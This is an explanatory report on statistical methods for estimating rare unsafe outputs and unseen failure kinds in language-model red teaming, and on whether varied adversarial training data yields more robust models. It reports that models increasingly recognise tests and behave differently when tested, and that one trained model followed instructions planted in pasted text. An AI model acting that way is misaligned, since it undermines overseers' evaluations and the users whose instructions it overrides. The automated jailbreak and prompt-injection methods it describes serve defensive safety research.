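Coverage scores describe what a search found. The search may have missed unsafe replies too rare to appear in the sample, or whole kinds of failure, and these gaps need separate estimates. Suppose two models each give an unsafe reply to 1% of café requests. The first model's unsafe replies are all the same fake breakfast review, while the second's are spread over 50 kinds of failure. In 1,000 replies, each model will give about ten unsafe ones. Those ten are enough to show the first model's only kind of failure, but at most about a fifth of the second's.

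### Sampling one prompt many times

If a model gives an unsafe reply to a prompt with probability p, one sample misses it with probability 1 − p, and N independent samples all miss it with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of seeing at least one unsafe reply is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N

| Probability of an unsafe reply | 16 samples | 1,000 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
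| 1% | 15% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 9.5% | 63% |

A small sample with no unsafe replies is weak evidence of safety. If all 16 replies in a sample are safe, the probability of an unsafe reply could still be as high as about 17%, at 95% confidence. With 10,000 safe replies, that upper limit falls to about 0.03%.

The same arithmetic applies to training that corrects only the replies it samples. If training draws 16 replies to a prompt and the unsafe reply has a probability of 0.01%, more than 99.8% of batches contain nothing to correct. With GRPO, 16 refusals with equal scores produce no update from the reward, because they all match the group average. Even after 100 such batches, the chance of having sampled the unsafe reply is only 15%.

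Corrections also become less frequent as training succeeds. When the probability of an unsafe reply is 10%, most batches include one, but at 1% only about one batch in seven does. A developer can draw more samples or steer sampling towards varied replies, but a batch without unsafe replies doesn't show that a rare failure has gone.

Users draw far more samples than a training run does. If a model receives a million requests a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply, it will give one harmful reply a day on average.

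### Ten thousand replies to each request

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much harmful behaviour testing can miss when it samples only one reply per request. They took 313 harmful requests from a standard test set and used no disguise or trick to get past the models' safety training. For each request, they sampled 10,000 replies from each of five fairly small open models at temperature 1. A judge model scored every reply, and they counted a reply as harmful if it scored at least 0.75 out of 1. The table shows the share of requests that drew at least one harmful reply.

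| Model | One reply | 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The comparison changes the sampling method as well as the number of replies, because the single reply was built from the most probable token at each step. The number of replies still clearly matters, because the share of requests that got a harmful reply rose steadily as the researchers drew more samples at the same temperature. More sampling also changed the ranking of the models. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5 7B in small samples, but to more after about 1,000 samples each.

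With this many samples, even rare mistakes by the judge matter. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000, at random, 63% of the requests that never drew a harmful reply would appear to have drawn one. The result for Olmo suggests that the judge's error rate was lower, because even if every flagged Olmo reply were a mistake, a rate of about two in 100,000, equal for all requests, would explain the 17.9%. The same rate could not explain the 74% for Llama 3.1 8B. But the judge may make more mistakes on some models' replies than on others', so a person should check the flagged replies before anyone relies on the exact percentages.

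Luo and Gowda (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, reached a more reassuring conclusion. They sampled up to five replies per prompt from small models and found that about three captured most of the harmful behaviour they could observe. But if the share of prompts with an unsafe reply levels off within five samples, that shows only that the common failures have appeared. Suppose half of the prompts in a test have a 50% chance of an unsafe reply per sample, and the other half have a 0.01% chance. After three samples each, 44% of prompts will have drawn an unsafe reply, and after five, 48%. The share seems to be levelling off just below 50%, but after 30,000 samples it would reach about 97%.

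A few samples can be enough to find out what a model usually does, but a tester who wants to know whether a harmful reply is possible needs thousands. For Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1, Larsen found that the label from a single reply agreed with the result from many samples 90.3% of the time. With three replies, agreement rose to about 95%.

### Reweighting replies from another model

Importance sampling reduces the number of replies needed to estimate a rare probability. The tester samples from a second model, called the proposal, that gives unsafe replies more often. Each unsafe reply then counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to write it:

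Estimated probability = (1/k) × Σ [p(x) / q(x)] × h(x)

The sum runs over k replies from the proposal. For each reply x, p(x) is its probability under the original model, q(x) is its probability under the proposal, and h(x) is 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 if it isn't.

Suppose the original model writes a certain unsafe café review with probability 0.0001 and the proposal writes it with probability 0.2. In 500 replies from the proposal, the review will appear about 100 times. Each appearance has a weight of 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001, which is correct. With 500 replies from the original model, the tester would have only about a 5% chance of seeing the review.

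Angell and colleagues report that this method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and that 500 replies were enough to estimate probabilities of around 0.0001. They also tested it on flattery and made-up facts in reply to harmless requests. It was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for rarer behaviour.

The researchers checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples, which give imprecise estimates for rare events. Ten harmful replies in 10,000, for example, are compatible with a true probability between about 0.0005 and 0.0018. The researchers left out requests that produced no harmful reply in 10,000 samples, so the comparison provides little evidence of how accurate their estimates are for the rarest failures. One published estimate is about five in a trillion, which no feasible amount of ordinary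 sampling could confirm.

The method also depends on the proposal. If the proposal often produces fake reviews but almost never the owner's address, a test of 1,000 replies may miss the address and give an estimate that looks precise but is too low. The version in the study requires access to the model's parameters, which outside testers of commercial models usually lack.

An accurate estimate for one wording may not apply to another. Angell and colleagues had a language model rewrite 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. Harmless-looking changes in wording often shifted the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Qwen2.5 7B, the probability was 0.0002 with the original wording and 0.45 with the worst rewrite.

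The researchers then used 30% of the rewrites to predict the highest risk among the rest, and the predictions were fairly accurate. If F(t) is the share of wordings whose probability of harm is at most t, the chance that the worst of n new wordings exceeds t is 1 − F(t)^n. The researchers split the rewrites at random, so most requests probably had wordings in both parts. The result therefore supports predictions about new wordings of familiar requests more than about new kinds of request.

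### Estimating the kinds that have not appeared

All these probabilities are for unsafe replies as a single class. To estimate how many kinds of failure testing has not yet found, a tester can borrow ecologists' methods for estimating the number of unseen animal species. The best known is the Good–Turing estimator. According to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), I. J. Good published it in 1953, based on work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, the British wartime codebreaking centre.

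Suppose a tester collects 200 failures and sorts them into 20 classes. Eight classes appeared once, four appeared twice, and the other eight appeared more often. The estimated probability that the next failure belongs to a new class is

Unseen probability = f₁ / n

Here f₁ is the number of classes that appeared once and n is the number of failures, so the estimate is 8/200, or 4%. To see why this works, we can set aside each failure in turn and check whether its class appears among the other 199. For eight of the 200 it doesn't, so 4% of the failures would have been new to someone who had seen all the others.

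The 4% is a share of failures, not of all replies. If the 200 failures came from 10,000 replies, the chance that the next reply shows a new kind of failure is 8/10,000, or 0.08%. The 4% estimate has a margin of error of about four percentage points.

The Chao1 estimator, which the statistician Anne Chao published in 1984, gives a lower bound on the total number of classes:

Chao1 = S + f₁² / (2f₂)

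S is the number of classes found and f₂ is the number that appeared twice. In the example, this gives 20 + 64/8 = 28, so the tester has probably missed at least eight classes.

The bound comes from comparing f₀, f₁ and f₂, the numbers of classes that appear zero, one and two times in the sample. If a rare class appears λ times on average, its chances of appearing zero, one and two times are about e^(−λ), λe^(−λ) and λ²e^(−λ)/2. Adding these up over all classes gives the expected values of f₀, f₁ and f₂. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then shows that, for these expected values, f₁² is at most 2f₀f₂, so f₀ is at least f₁²/(2f₂). The bound applies to expected values, so the estimate from a single sample can still be too high. A common correction for small samples lowers the estimate in the example from 28 to 25.6.

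Chao1 can't give an upper limit on the number of classes, because extremely rare classes are unlikely to appear in a sample. The missing 4% could be eight classes with a probability of 0.5% each or 800 with a probability of 0.005% each, and 200 failures are too few to rule out either. A developer might be able to fix eight more problems one by one, but 800 would need a more general solution.

### Splitting and merging classes

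Both estimates depend on the rule for calling two failures the same. The table shows how the estimates change when the tester sorts the same 200 failures more coarsely or more finely.

| Sorting rule | Classes found | Appeared once | Appeared twice | Unseen probability | Chao1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 8 | 4 | 4% | 28 |
| Coarser: four one-off classes join large ones | 16 | 4 | 4 | 2% | 18 |
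| Finer: a large class loses 12 failures, each now its own class | 32 | 20 | 4 | 10% | 82 |

If every failure is its own class, the unseen probability is 100% however long the tester searches, and it is 0% if all failures are in one class.

Splitting a class can lower the Chao1 estimate. If the tester divides a class of four failures into two pairs, the number of observed classes rises to 21, but the estimated total falls from 28 to 26.3. Splitting can't lower the Good–Turing estimate, because a class that appeared only once can't be split.

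The same thing happens with real data. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) used a related estimate of how much of a wearable motion sensor's use lacked enough data. They divided 14 activities, such as walking, into 44 and then 78 states, based on the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement. Each division raised the share of use in states with little data. With an even finer division, about 95% of use fell in states with fewer than five examples. A high figure may therefore reflect narrow classes as much as a lack of testing, so testers should report estimates for both coarse and fine classes.

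### From software bugs to model answers

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied these methods to software testing. A fuzzer is a program that feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to the software. Each input corresponds to an animal, and what it triggers, such as a crash or a path through the code, corresponds to a species. If a fuzzer has found no security flaw after a week, the estimated probability that the next input triggers something new indicates how likely that input is to reveal a flaw.

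Böhme distinguishes two meanings of coverage, the share of probability that belongs to classes already found and the share of classes found. In the example of 200 failures, the tester has covered about 96% of the probability but at most about 71% of the classes (20 out of an estimated 28 or more).

Confusing them can lead to a large underestimate. McCabe and colleagues estimate the semantic alphabet size, the number of meaning classes a model could produce in reply to a question. One of their formulas divides the number of observed classes by the Good–Turing estimate of covered probability. For the 200 failures, it gives 20/0.96, or about 21 classes, well below Chao1's lower bound of 28. The formula would be right if all classes were equally common, but classes of failure rarely are.

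The formula is also unreliable in small samples. It adds nothing when no class appears exactly once, and it is undefined when every answer is in its own class. McCabe and colleagues therefore combine it with an estimate based on how strongly the answers entail one another. With ten answers per question, correcting semantic entropy with the combined estimate brought it closer to a 100-answer reference for all five models on all four question sets. Errors by the entailment model can still create one-off classes and make the range of answers look larger than it is.

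Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, used Chao1 to estimate how many useful instructions for a prompt their search had not yet found. They matched instructions by shared words, so a paraphrase could count as a new instruction. They note that the estimate covers only what their sampling methods could eventually find.

A tester deciding whether to continue may care more about how many new classes the next round will find than about the total. Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, treats these as separate problems. For a short extension, the usual forecast multiplies f₁ by the size of the extension relative to the original sample, then makes smaller corrections for classes that appeared more often. In the example, 50 more failures would add about 1.8 new classes. Forecasts become much less reliable when the new search is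 several times longer than the old one. Chao1 estimates the total, not the next round's finds. When *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) asked a model one question 15 times, Chao's method therefore overestimated how many new meanings would appear in the next round.

### Why search programs break the assumptions

The Good–Turing and Chao1 formulas assume that every observation is an independent draw from the same distribution. Red-teaming programs violate this assumption because they use earlier results to decide what to try next. A program rewarded only for success may repeat one attack 200 times, which gives a Good–Turing estimate of 0% for the unseen probability. A program that fills a grid and moves on after one success per cell finds every class exactly once, which gives an estimate of 100%. Both programs could be attacking the same model, so the estimates depend more on the search method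 than on the model's failures.

Fuzzers adapt too, because many of them modify inputs that have already triggered something new. Böhme ran one on six programs for a combined 8.2 months and found that the estimates were reasonably accurate despite this adaptation and improved as the fuzzer ran longer. This is encouraging for red teaming, but fuzzers run far more tests than most red-teaming efforts. The estimates also describe what the fuzzer would find next, which may differ from what users would encounter.

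Even without adaptation, failures may come in groups. Eriksson notes that butterflies cluster by place, so a collector should treat days rather than individual butterflies as independent. Failures can cluster by prompt in the same way. Suppose a tester sends ten prompts 20 times each, and each prompt always produces its own kind of failure. Every kind appears 20 times, so the estimated unseen probability is 0%. But if the tester counts each kind once per prompt, all ten appear once and the estimate is 100%. Counting by prompt is the right method for predicting what an eleventh prompt will reveal.

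As of December 2026, no published red-teaming study appears to apply Good–Turing or Chao1 to classes of attack. The closest application is to ordinary use of coding agents. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops an upper bound on the probability that the next session contains a kind of failure testers have not yet seen. Testers can check the bound after every session and stop when it is low enough, whereas stopping this way with an ordinary estimate would tend to make the result too optimistic.

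The method works like a series of bets against the claim that the unseen probability is still above some threshold. With a threshold of 10% and a stake of half the bettor's money, each session without a new kind of failure multiplies the money by 1.05, and each session with one multiplies it by 0.55. If the claim is true, the bettor has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting amount, so reaching it is good evidence that the probability has fallen below 10%. That would take 62 sessions in a row without a new kind of failure. The full method averages over many stakes and starting times, because early sessions usually reveal many new kinds of failure.

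Li and colleagues tested the bound on about 5,000 real coding sessions, using a language model to identify failures and sort them into 538 categories. They repeatedly drew sessions at random from these, so they knew the true unseen probability at every step. That probability started at about 15% and was below 10% after 3,000 sessions. The bound stayed above the true value throughout in 97.3% of trials, and it was tighter than bounds based on Good–Turing. On average, testers would need 3,045 sessions to show that the probability was below 10%.

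Much of that slow progress comes from how narrow the categories are. About 15% of the 5,000 sessions were failures, or roughly 750, so the 538 categories contain fewer than 1.5 failures each on average. With broader categories, the unseen probability would have fallen faster, even if the agent had behaved in exactly the same way.

The method allows testers to choose tasks adaptively if they know how likely each task was to appear in the test and how likely it is in real use. They can then reweight the results, much as in importance sampling. These probabilities are hard to get in red teaming, where a program invents new attacks and nobody knows how often users would send them. A practical alternative is to use adaptive search to find failures and a separate random sample of realistic prompts to estimate how much unsafe behaviour remains unseen.

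The bound also does not depend on how severe a failure is. A kind of failure with a probability of one in a million barely affects it, even if one occurrence would be disastrous.

### Full lists and unrepresentative tests

Tests can fill every category in a taxonomy and still miss kinds of failure. If labellers must put each failure in one of eight categories, and all eight appear many times, both estimators will estimate that no classes are missing. They can detect new classes only if labellers are free to create them. Tests that cover every broad category may also miss narrower classes. The attacks in the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reach all eight categories of its taxonomy but not all 17 of the classes within them. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) recommends that benchmarks list the types of risk they leave out, which helps with known gaps but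 not with failures nobody has thought of.

A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. If a model refuses a request because it has recognised a test, drawing 10,000 more replies in the same test will give a more precise estimate of how often it refuses in tests, not of how often it refuses in real use.

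## Do more varied unsafe examples produce safer models?

Developers train models on the failures that red teaming finds, either by making unsafe replies less likely or by rewarding the model for resisting attacks. Many red-teaming papers argue that this works better when the examples are varied. The argument is plausible, because a model that has learned to avoid one fake café review might still write others.

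The argument is hard to test because a search that finds more varied failures often also finds more failures in total and covers more prompts. A fair test would change the variety of the examples while keeping their number and prompts the same. It would then try the trained models on attacks that were not in the training data.

### Choosing replies that are far apart

One direct test comes from Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026), in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*. Their method, Progressive Diverse Population Sampling (PDPS), keeps the prompt fixed and searches among the model's replies. It begins many short partial replies, keeps some of them, extends those, and repeats this until it has a small set of complete replies. At each stage it looks for the subset with the highest value of

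average likelihood + λ × mean pairwise distance

The likelihood of a partial reply is the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities, and including it helps keep out gibberish. The distance is the angle between two embeddings taken from the model's own internal activations. The weight λ is large enough that a difference of 0.02 in mean distance outweighs the whole possible range of likelihood, so the choice depends mostly on distance. PDPS relies on refusals being similar to each other and unsafe replies being different from them, so a widely spread set will probably include some unsafe replies. It does not use a judge of harmfulness to select them.

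The researchers compared PDPS with independent sampling and with diverse beam search, an older method that builds several replies at once and penalises them for choosing the same tokens. They scored the unsafe replies on nine measures. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, with 64 replies per request. Unigram entropy measures how evenly a text uses its words, and BERTScore diversity compares texts using the embeddings of their individual tokens.

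| Measure | More diverse if | Independent sampling | Diverse beam search | PDPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-1 | Higher | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Distinct-2 | Higher | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| Self-BLEU, one word | Lower | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Self-BLEU, up to two words | Lower | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| Self-BLEU, up to three words | Lower | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Self-BLEU, up to four words | Lower | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
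| Unigram entropy | Higher | 5.46 | 5.31 | 5.81 |
| Cosine distance | Higher | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| BERTScore diversity | Higher | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.34 |

PDPS produced the most diverse unsafe replies on all nine measures, and did so again for this model on three other sets of requests. For the other three models, it beat independent sampling on most but not all measures.

The cosine result is partly circular. PDPS selects replies by the angle between their embeddings, and cosine distance also measures such an angle, so the selection was designed to produce a high score. But PDPS selects from all replies, including refusals, while the score covers only the unsafe ones. The word-based measures also improved, and they are better evidence because PDPS doesn't select directly on wording.

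None of the nine measures counts the different kinds of failure. Mean pairwise distance can be high even when the replies are near-copies grouped in a few distant clusters. Each average also includes only the requests for which that method found at least two unsafe replies, so the three columns are averages over different sets of requests.

### More variety or more examples?

Hajra and colleagues then used GRPO to train a model on the unsafe replies from each method, with those replies as negative examples and the model's own refusals as positive ones. To test the result, they sampled 64 replies per request and counted a success if any reply was unsafe.

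| Source of the unsafe examples | Attack success rate after training | Fall from the starting rate |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 75% | – |
| Independent sampling | 36% | 39 points |
| Diverse beam search | 41% | 34 points |
| PDPS | 24% | 51 points |

According to the paper's abstract, PDPS gives "33% and 41% greater reductions" than the two baselines. These figures compare the final success rates: 24% is 33% lower than 36% and 41% lower than 41%, or 12 and 17 percentage points lower. The abstract's wording suggests a comparison of the reductions themselves, which were 51 points for PDPS and 39 and 34 points for the baselines. By that measure, the PDPS reduction was 31% and 50% greater.

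The experiment probably didn't compare equal numbers of unsafe examples. The researchers collected whatever unsafe replies each method found among its 64, and they describe no step to equalise the totals. In their earlier tests, PDPS found at least one unsafe reply for 96% of requests, averaged over four models and four sets of requests, compared with 70% for independent sampling and 61% for diverse beam search. PDPS also usually found more unsafe replies per successful request than independent sampling. A model trained on PDPS's examples may therefore have had more corrections, on more kinds of request.

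The method itself causes this problem. Most replies to a harmful request are similar refusals. Selecting for distance between replies therefore removes refusals and leaves more room for unsafe replies, so the number of unsafe replies rises along with variety.

On average, the methods that found unsafe replies to more requests also produced safer models, so the number of examples could explain the result as well as their variety could. The order of the three methods changes from model to model. On Qwen2.5-7B, diverse beam search found unsafe replies to more AdvBench requests than independent sampling (88% against 75%), although its unsafe replies were less varied. Counting the examples used in each training run would help separate the two explanations.

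A better comparison would continue independent sampling until it had as many unsafe replies to each request as PDPS, then train a separate model on each set. It should also repeat the training several times. The paper reports only one figure for each model, and if these figures come from 100 requests, as in its other tests, each has a margin of error of eight to ten points. The comparison also reports only the attack success rate, which a model can lower by refusing more requests of every kind, so a full test would include harmless requests.

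### Attacks that were not in the training data

Even a fair version of the PDPS experiment might show only that a model had learned to refuse familiar requests. The stronger claim is that varied training helps against new kinds of attack. Damianakis and Psounis support this claim by citing a result on prompt injection from *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

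In a pilot experiment, the researchers trained the small model Qwen3-4B to resist a mixture of fixed attacks and attacks from RL-Hammer, a program that uses reinforcement learning to find attacks that succeed. RL-Hammer's attacks mostly followed two templates. After training, the model was more vulnerable to InjecAgent, a family of attacks it had not seen, but less vulnerable on the paper's broader tests.

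| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, InjecAgent family | 25.7% | 30.7% |
| Attack success, average of five held-out families | 33.3% | 19.6% |
| Attack success, search that adapts to the model | 57.5% | 40.0% |
| User's task completed despite an attack | 44.5% | 40.8% |
| User's task completed with no attack | 61.9% | 49.5% |

The rise from 25.7% to 30.7% is weak evidence that clustered examples are harmful. The two rates are from before and after all the training, so the rise doesn't isolate the effect of adding RL-Hammer's attacks. No second model received an equal number of varied attacks. If the rates cover all 420 attacked cases in the study's test set, the rise is about 21 more successful attacks, and the margin of error is about as large.

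The average over five families doesn't clearly support the opposite view either. Two of the five have the same names as the templates on which RL-Hammer's attacks clustered, so the model had probably been trained on very similar attacks. Given the fall in the overall average and the rise in InjecAgent, the other four families must have fallen by about 18 points on average. Results for each family would show whether the fall came mainly from the two with matching names.

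The same paper proposes a reward for variety, as part of a defence called RETA. The researchers rejected embedding distance between attacks because two attacks can be worded alike and still mislead the agent in different ways. Instead, a language model describes the strategy behind each attack, and a program finds a small set of elements that recur in these descriptions. A judge model then scores from 1 to 5 how fully those elements explain a new attack:

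Diversity reward = 1 − (score − 1)/4

An attack earns 0 if known elements explain it completely, and 0.75 if it has a score of 2. Successful attacks that score 1 or 2 go into the archive from which the program learns its next set of elements, so repeating them soon earns less.

To test the reward, the researchers ran RL-Hammer with and without it for five phases and trained a new defender on the attacks from each phase. They measured success with one held-out family. From the first phase to the last, the success rate rose from 20% to 25% without the reward and fell from 50% to 20% with it. The trends favour the reward, but the two runs began 30 points apart, and the run with the reward only fell to the rate at which the other had started. Repeated runs would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

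A later comparison in the paper shows a larger effect, but the training sets differed in more than variety. The attack success rate on the held-out families was 26.0% after training on fixed attacks alone and 4.19% after training on attacks from the search with the diversity reward. The second set consisted of attacks that had already worked on the model, so it may have been harder as well as more varied. Two figures for the model trained on the second set also appear elsewhere in the paper for a model trained differently, which may be a copying error.

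*Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a fair test. As Damianakis and Psounis summarise it, the study fixed the training set's size and found that robustness to unseen jailbreaks (requests written to get around a model's refusals) improved as the training attacks covered more skills, so a larger training set can't explain the improvement. But a set that covers more skills might include one that is especially useful for training, so the choice of skills could matter as well as their number.

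Covering more skills could help because later attacks often reuse and recombine elements of earlier ones, a finding that He, Wang and colleagues attribute to the jailbreak study. Suppose each attack combines two of ten elements, giving 45 possible pairs. A training set that covers all ten elements contains both parts of every pair, while one that covers five contains both parts of only ten pairs (22%), however many examples it has. This reasoning does not extend to attacks that use an eleventh element, and it is no reason to expect greater embedding distance alone to help.

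Some evidence suggests that varied examples may not be necessary. Damianakis and Psounis note that SecAlign, a defence trained on only two simple types of attack, reportedly resisted stronger attacks absent from its training. But attackers who adapted to the defence later broke its successor, so the early tests may have been too easy to show whether narrow training generalises.

Training can also leave gaps unrelated to attack technique. Damianakis and Psounis describe an example from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5. After training to recognise injections in tool results, early versions became more likely to follow instructions planted in text users had pasted. A set of attacks that all arrived through tools could cover every known technique and still miss this problem.

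Filling gaps in the data may help safety monitors too. In *STEPSAFE*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor that checks each action an agent proposes. They added red-team examples of violations that were rare in their existing data, and the monitor improved on every overall measure. The additions made the training set larger as well as broader, so, as with the PDPS experiment, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from breadth.

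### How trained attackers narrow

Rewarding an attack program only for success does little to keep its examples varied. Suppose an attacker uses two approaches equally often, and one succeeds 20% of the time and the other 10%. If each round of training multiplied an approach's share by its success rate, the ratio between them would double every round, reaching 32 to 1 after five rounds. The attacker would then use the better approach 97% of the time, although the other still worked. Real updates are less regular, but they also favor the more successful approach.

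Training a defender at the same time might prevent this, because the defender learns to resist the attacker's favourite attack and the attacker has to find another. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained the two together using AdvGRPO. The attacker's reward depends on how far the defender's reply meets a harmful goal and how closely the attack follows an assigned strategy. The defender gets a higher reward when the attack fails, and a separate reward for its replies to harmless requests. Tava's replication, *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (November 2026), found that the attacks still became less diverse.

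Tava did three training runs with Qwen2.5-14B as the attacker and Phi-4-mini as the defender. Each run had 12 rounds, and each round updated the attacker twice and the defender once. The setup was not an exact copy of AdvGRPO, because the attacker sent a single message, received no list of strategies, and earned a reward only for success.

The main measure, Attack Diversity Retention, compares the trained attacker with the same attacker before training:

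Attack Diversity Retention = Σ (distance after training) / Σ (distance before training)

Each sum runs over 25 harmful goals, and each distance is the mean cosine distance between the attacks written for one goal. If the distance falls from 0.30 to 0.15 for one goal and stays at 0.10 for another, retention for those two goals is 0.25/0.40, or 0.63. Because the measure compares attacks written for the same goal, a varied list of goals can't raise it.

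Before training, Tava decided to count diversity as reduced only if the whole 95% confidence interval for retention was below 0.75 and the attacker was still effective. No run met this standard at round 4 or 8, but all three met it at round 12.

| Result | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention, round 4 | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Retention, round 8 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Retention, round 12 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
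| Retention at round 12, attacks of similar length | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| First-attempt success, before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| First-attempt success, round 12 | 85% | 58% | 77% |

Retention declined unevenly. It rose to 1.41 after the first update in run 1 and to 1.66 after the second update in run 2, so someone who checked only then would have concluded that training made the attacks more varied. In run 1, it also rose from 0.66 to 0.83 between updates 16 and 18 before falling again.

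The attacks' success rate rose as their diversity fell, so a team watching only the success rate would have seen steady improvement. Success rate and diversity were strongly negatively correlated in every run (−0.84 to −0.91), but both also changed with training time, so the correlation doesn't show that lower diversity made the attacks more successful. Tava measured success against a fixed copy of the untrained defender, so changes in the defender could not affect the success rate.

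Longer attacks explain part of the decline. By the end, the average attack was 1.9, 1.2 and 2.1 times its original length in the three runs, and long attacks on a goal were closer together than short ones even before training. Comparing only attacks of similar length removed about a fifth of the loss. Some loss clearly remains, because all three intervals lie below 1. But the intervals extend above 0.75, so the runs would not have met Tava's standard on this measure. The correction for length is incomplete because the group of longest attacks had no upper length limit.

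The three runs ended with nearly the same retention but quite different mixtures of attack. Tava had a program match each successful attack to the most similar of seven descriptions of attack families, such as role play or hypothetical framing. In run 1, hypothetical framing made up 79% of the successes at the last update, and the effective number of families over the last four updates was about two. In run 3, the largest family made up 32%, and the effective number was about four. A defender in run 1 would have practised mostly on one kind of attack, a problem you can't see from the retention score alone. The labels are rough, because they use the same embeddings as the retention score and nobody checked them by hand.

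Tava stopped the runs after seeing that retention had fallen below 0.75, which may make the final figures look more certain than they are. The experiment didn't include a run against a fixed defender, so it can't show whether training the two models together sped up or slowed the narrowing. Tava also didn't test whether the defenders became weaker against other attacks. The experiment therefore supports the claim that attackers narrow, but not that narrowing makes the resulting models less safe.

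### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind seek variety

OpenAI met the same problem at a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained with about as much computing power as it uses for the reinforcement learning of a production model. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies. Tava's runs also had one defender each and fit this pattern.

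To fix this, OpenAI trained the attacker against many defenders at once. If the defenders resist different attacks, no single attack works on all of them, so the attacker has to look for each one's weakness. *GPT‑Red* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of the system, adds that the defenders improve during training, which forces the attacker to find stronger and more diverse attacks.

To check that this worked, the researchers trained an early version against nine fixed defenders, then tried the attacks that had beaten one defender on the other eight. The attacks often failed to transfer. In effect, this test counts two attacks as different if they work on different models, which matters more to a developer than whether they are worded differently. But a small change of phrasing might stop an attack from transferring, and two attacks that beat the same models might use unrelated strategies. For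 the final system, Wallace and colleagues report strong diversity "from qualitative inspection" and give no diversity score.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 and tested it on several kinds of unfamiliar attack. The researchers trained on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested on the stronger half. They also kept one dataset from each area of use, and all of agentic coding, out of training. On these tests, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. It also resisted every human-written attack from a 2025 competition, except one that the grader had marked wrongly.

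These results are better evidence of generalisation than GPT-Red's own success rate. According to OpenAI, GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which arrive in the conversation rather than in material an agent reads, now succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol only 0.05% of the time. But GPT-Red also supplied the training attacks, so that figure partly measures resistance to an attacker the model was trained against.

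Neither result isolates the effect of variety, because GPT-5.6 differs from earlier models in many other ways. In a smaller controlled experiment, Wallace and colleagues trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a fixed one, a fixed one that could test its attacks on the defender first, and one that learned alongside the defender. Defenders trained against the third kind were the most robust on held-out tests. That attacker was probably stronger as well as more varied, so a comparison of varied and repetitive attacks of equal strength is still missing.

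Google DeepMind rewards variety more explicitly. Damianakis and Psounis, citing its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), report that the company rewards its automated red teamer for finding fundamentally different ways of manipulating a model, not for new wordings. This reward should avoid the padding and rephrasing that can inflate embedding distance, if the system correctly judges what counts as a new technique. Google DeepMind has not published its list of techniques or any coverage figures, so outsiders can't check how it makes that judgment or compare the red teamer's range with GPT-Red's.

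One result from the same report suggests that a search can include a technique without finding its most effective versions. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios over 150 attempts, but in only 36% when the attacker had to use one particular technique throughout. The general attacker was also free to use that technique but found fewer successful attacks. A training set built from its successes could therefore cover many techniques and still lack the most effective versions of some of them.
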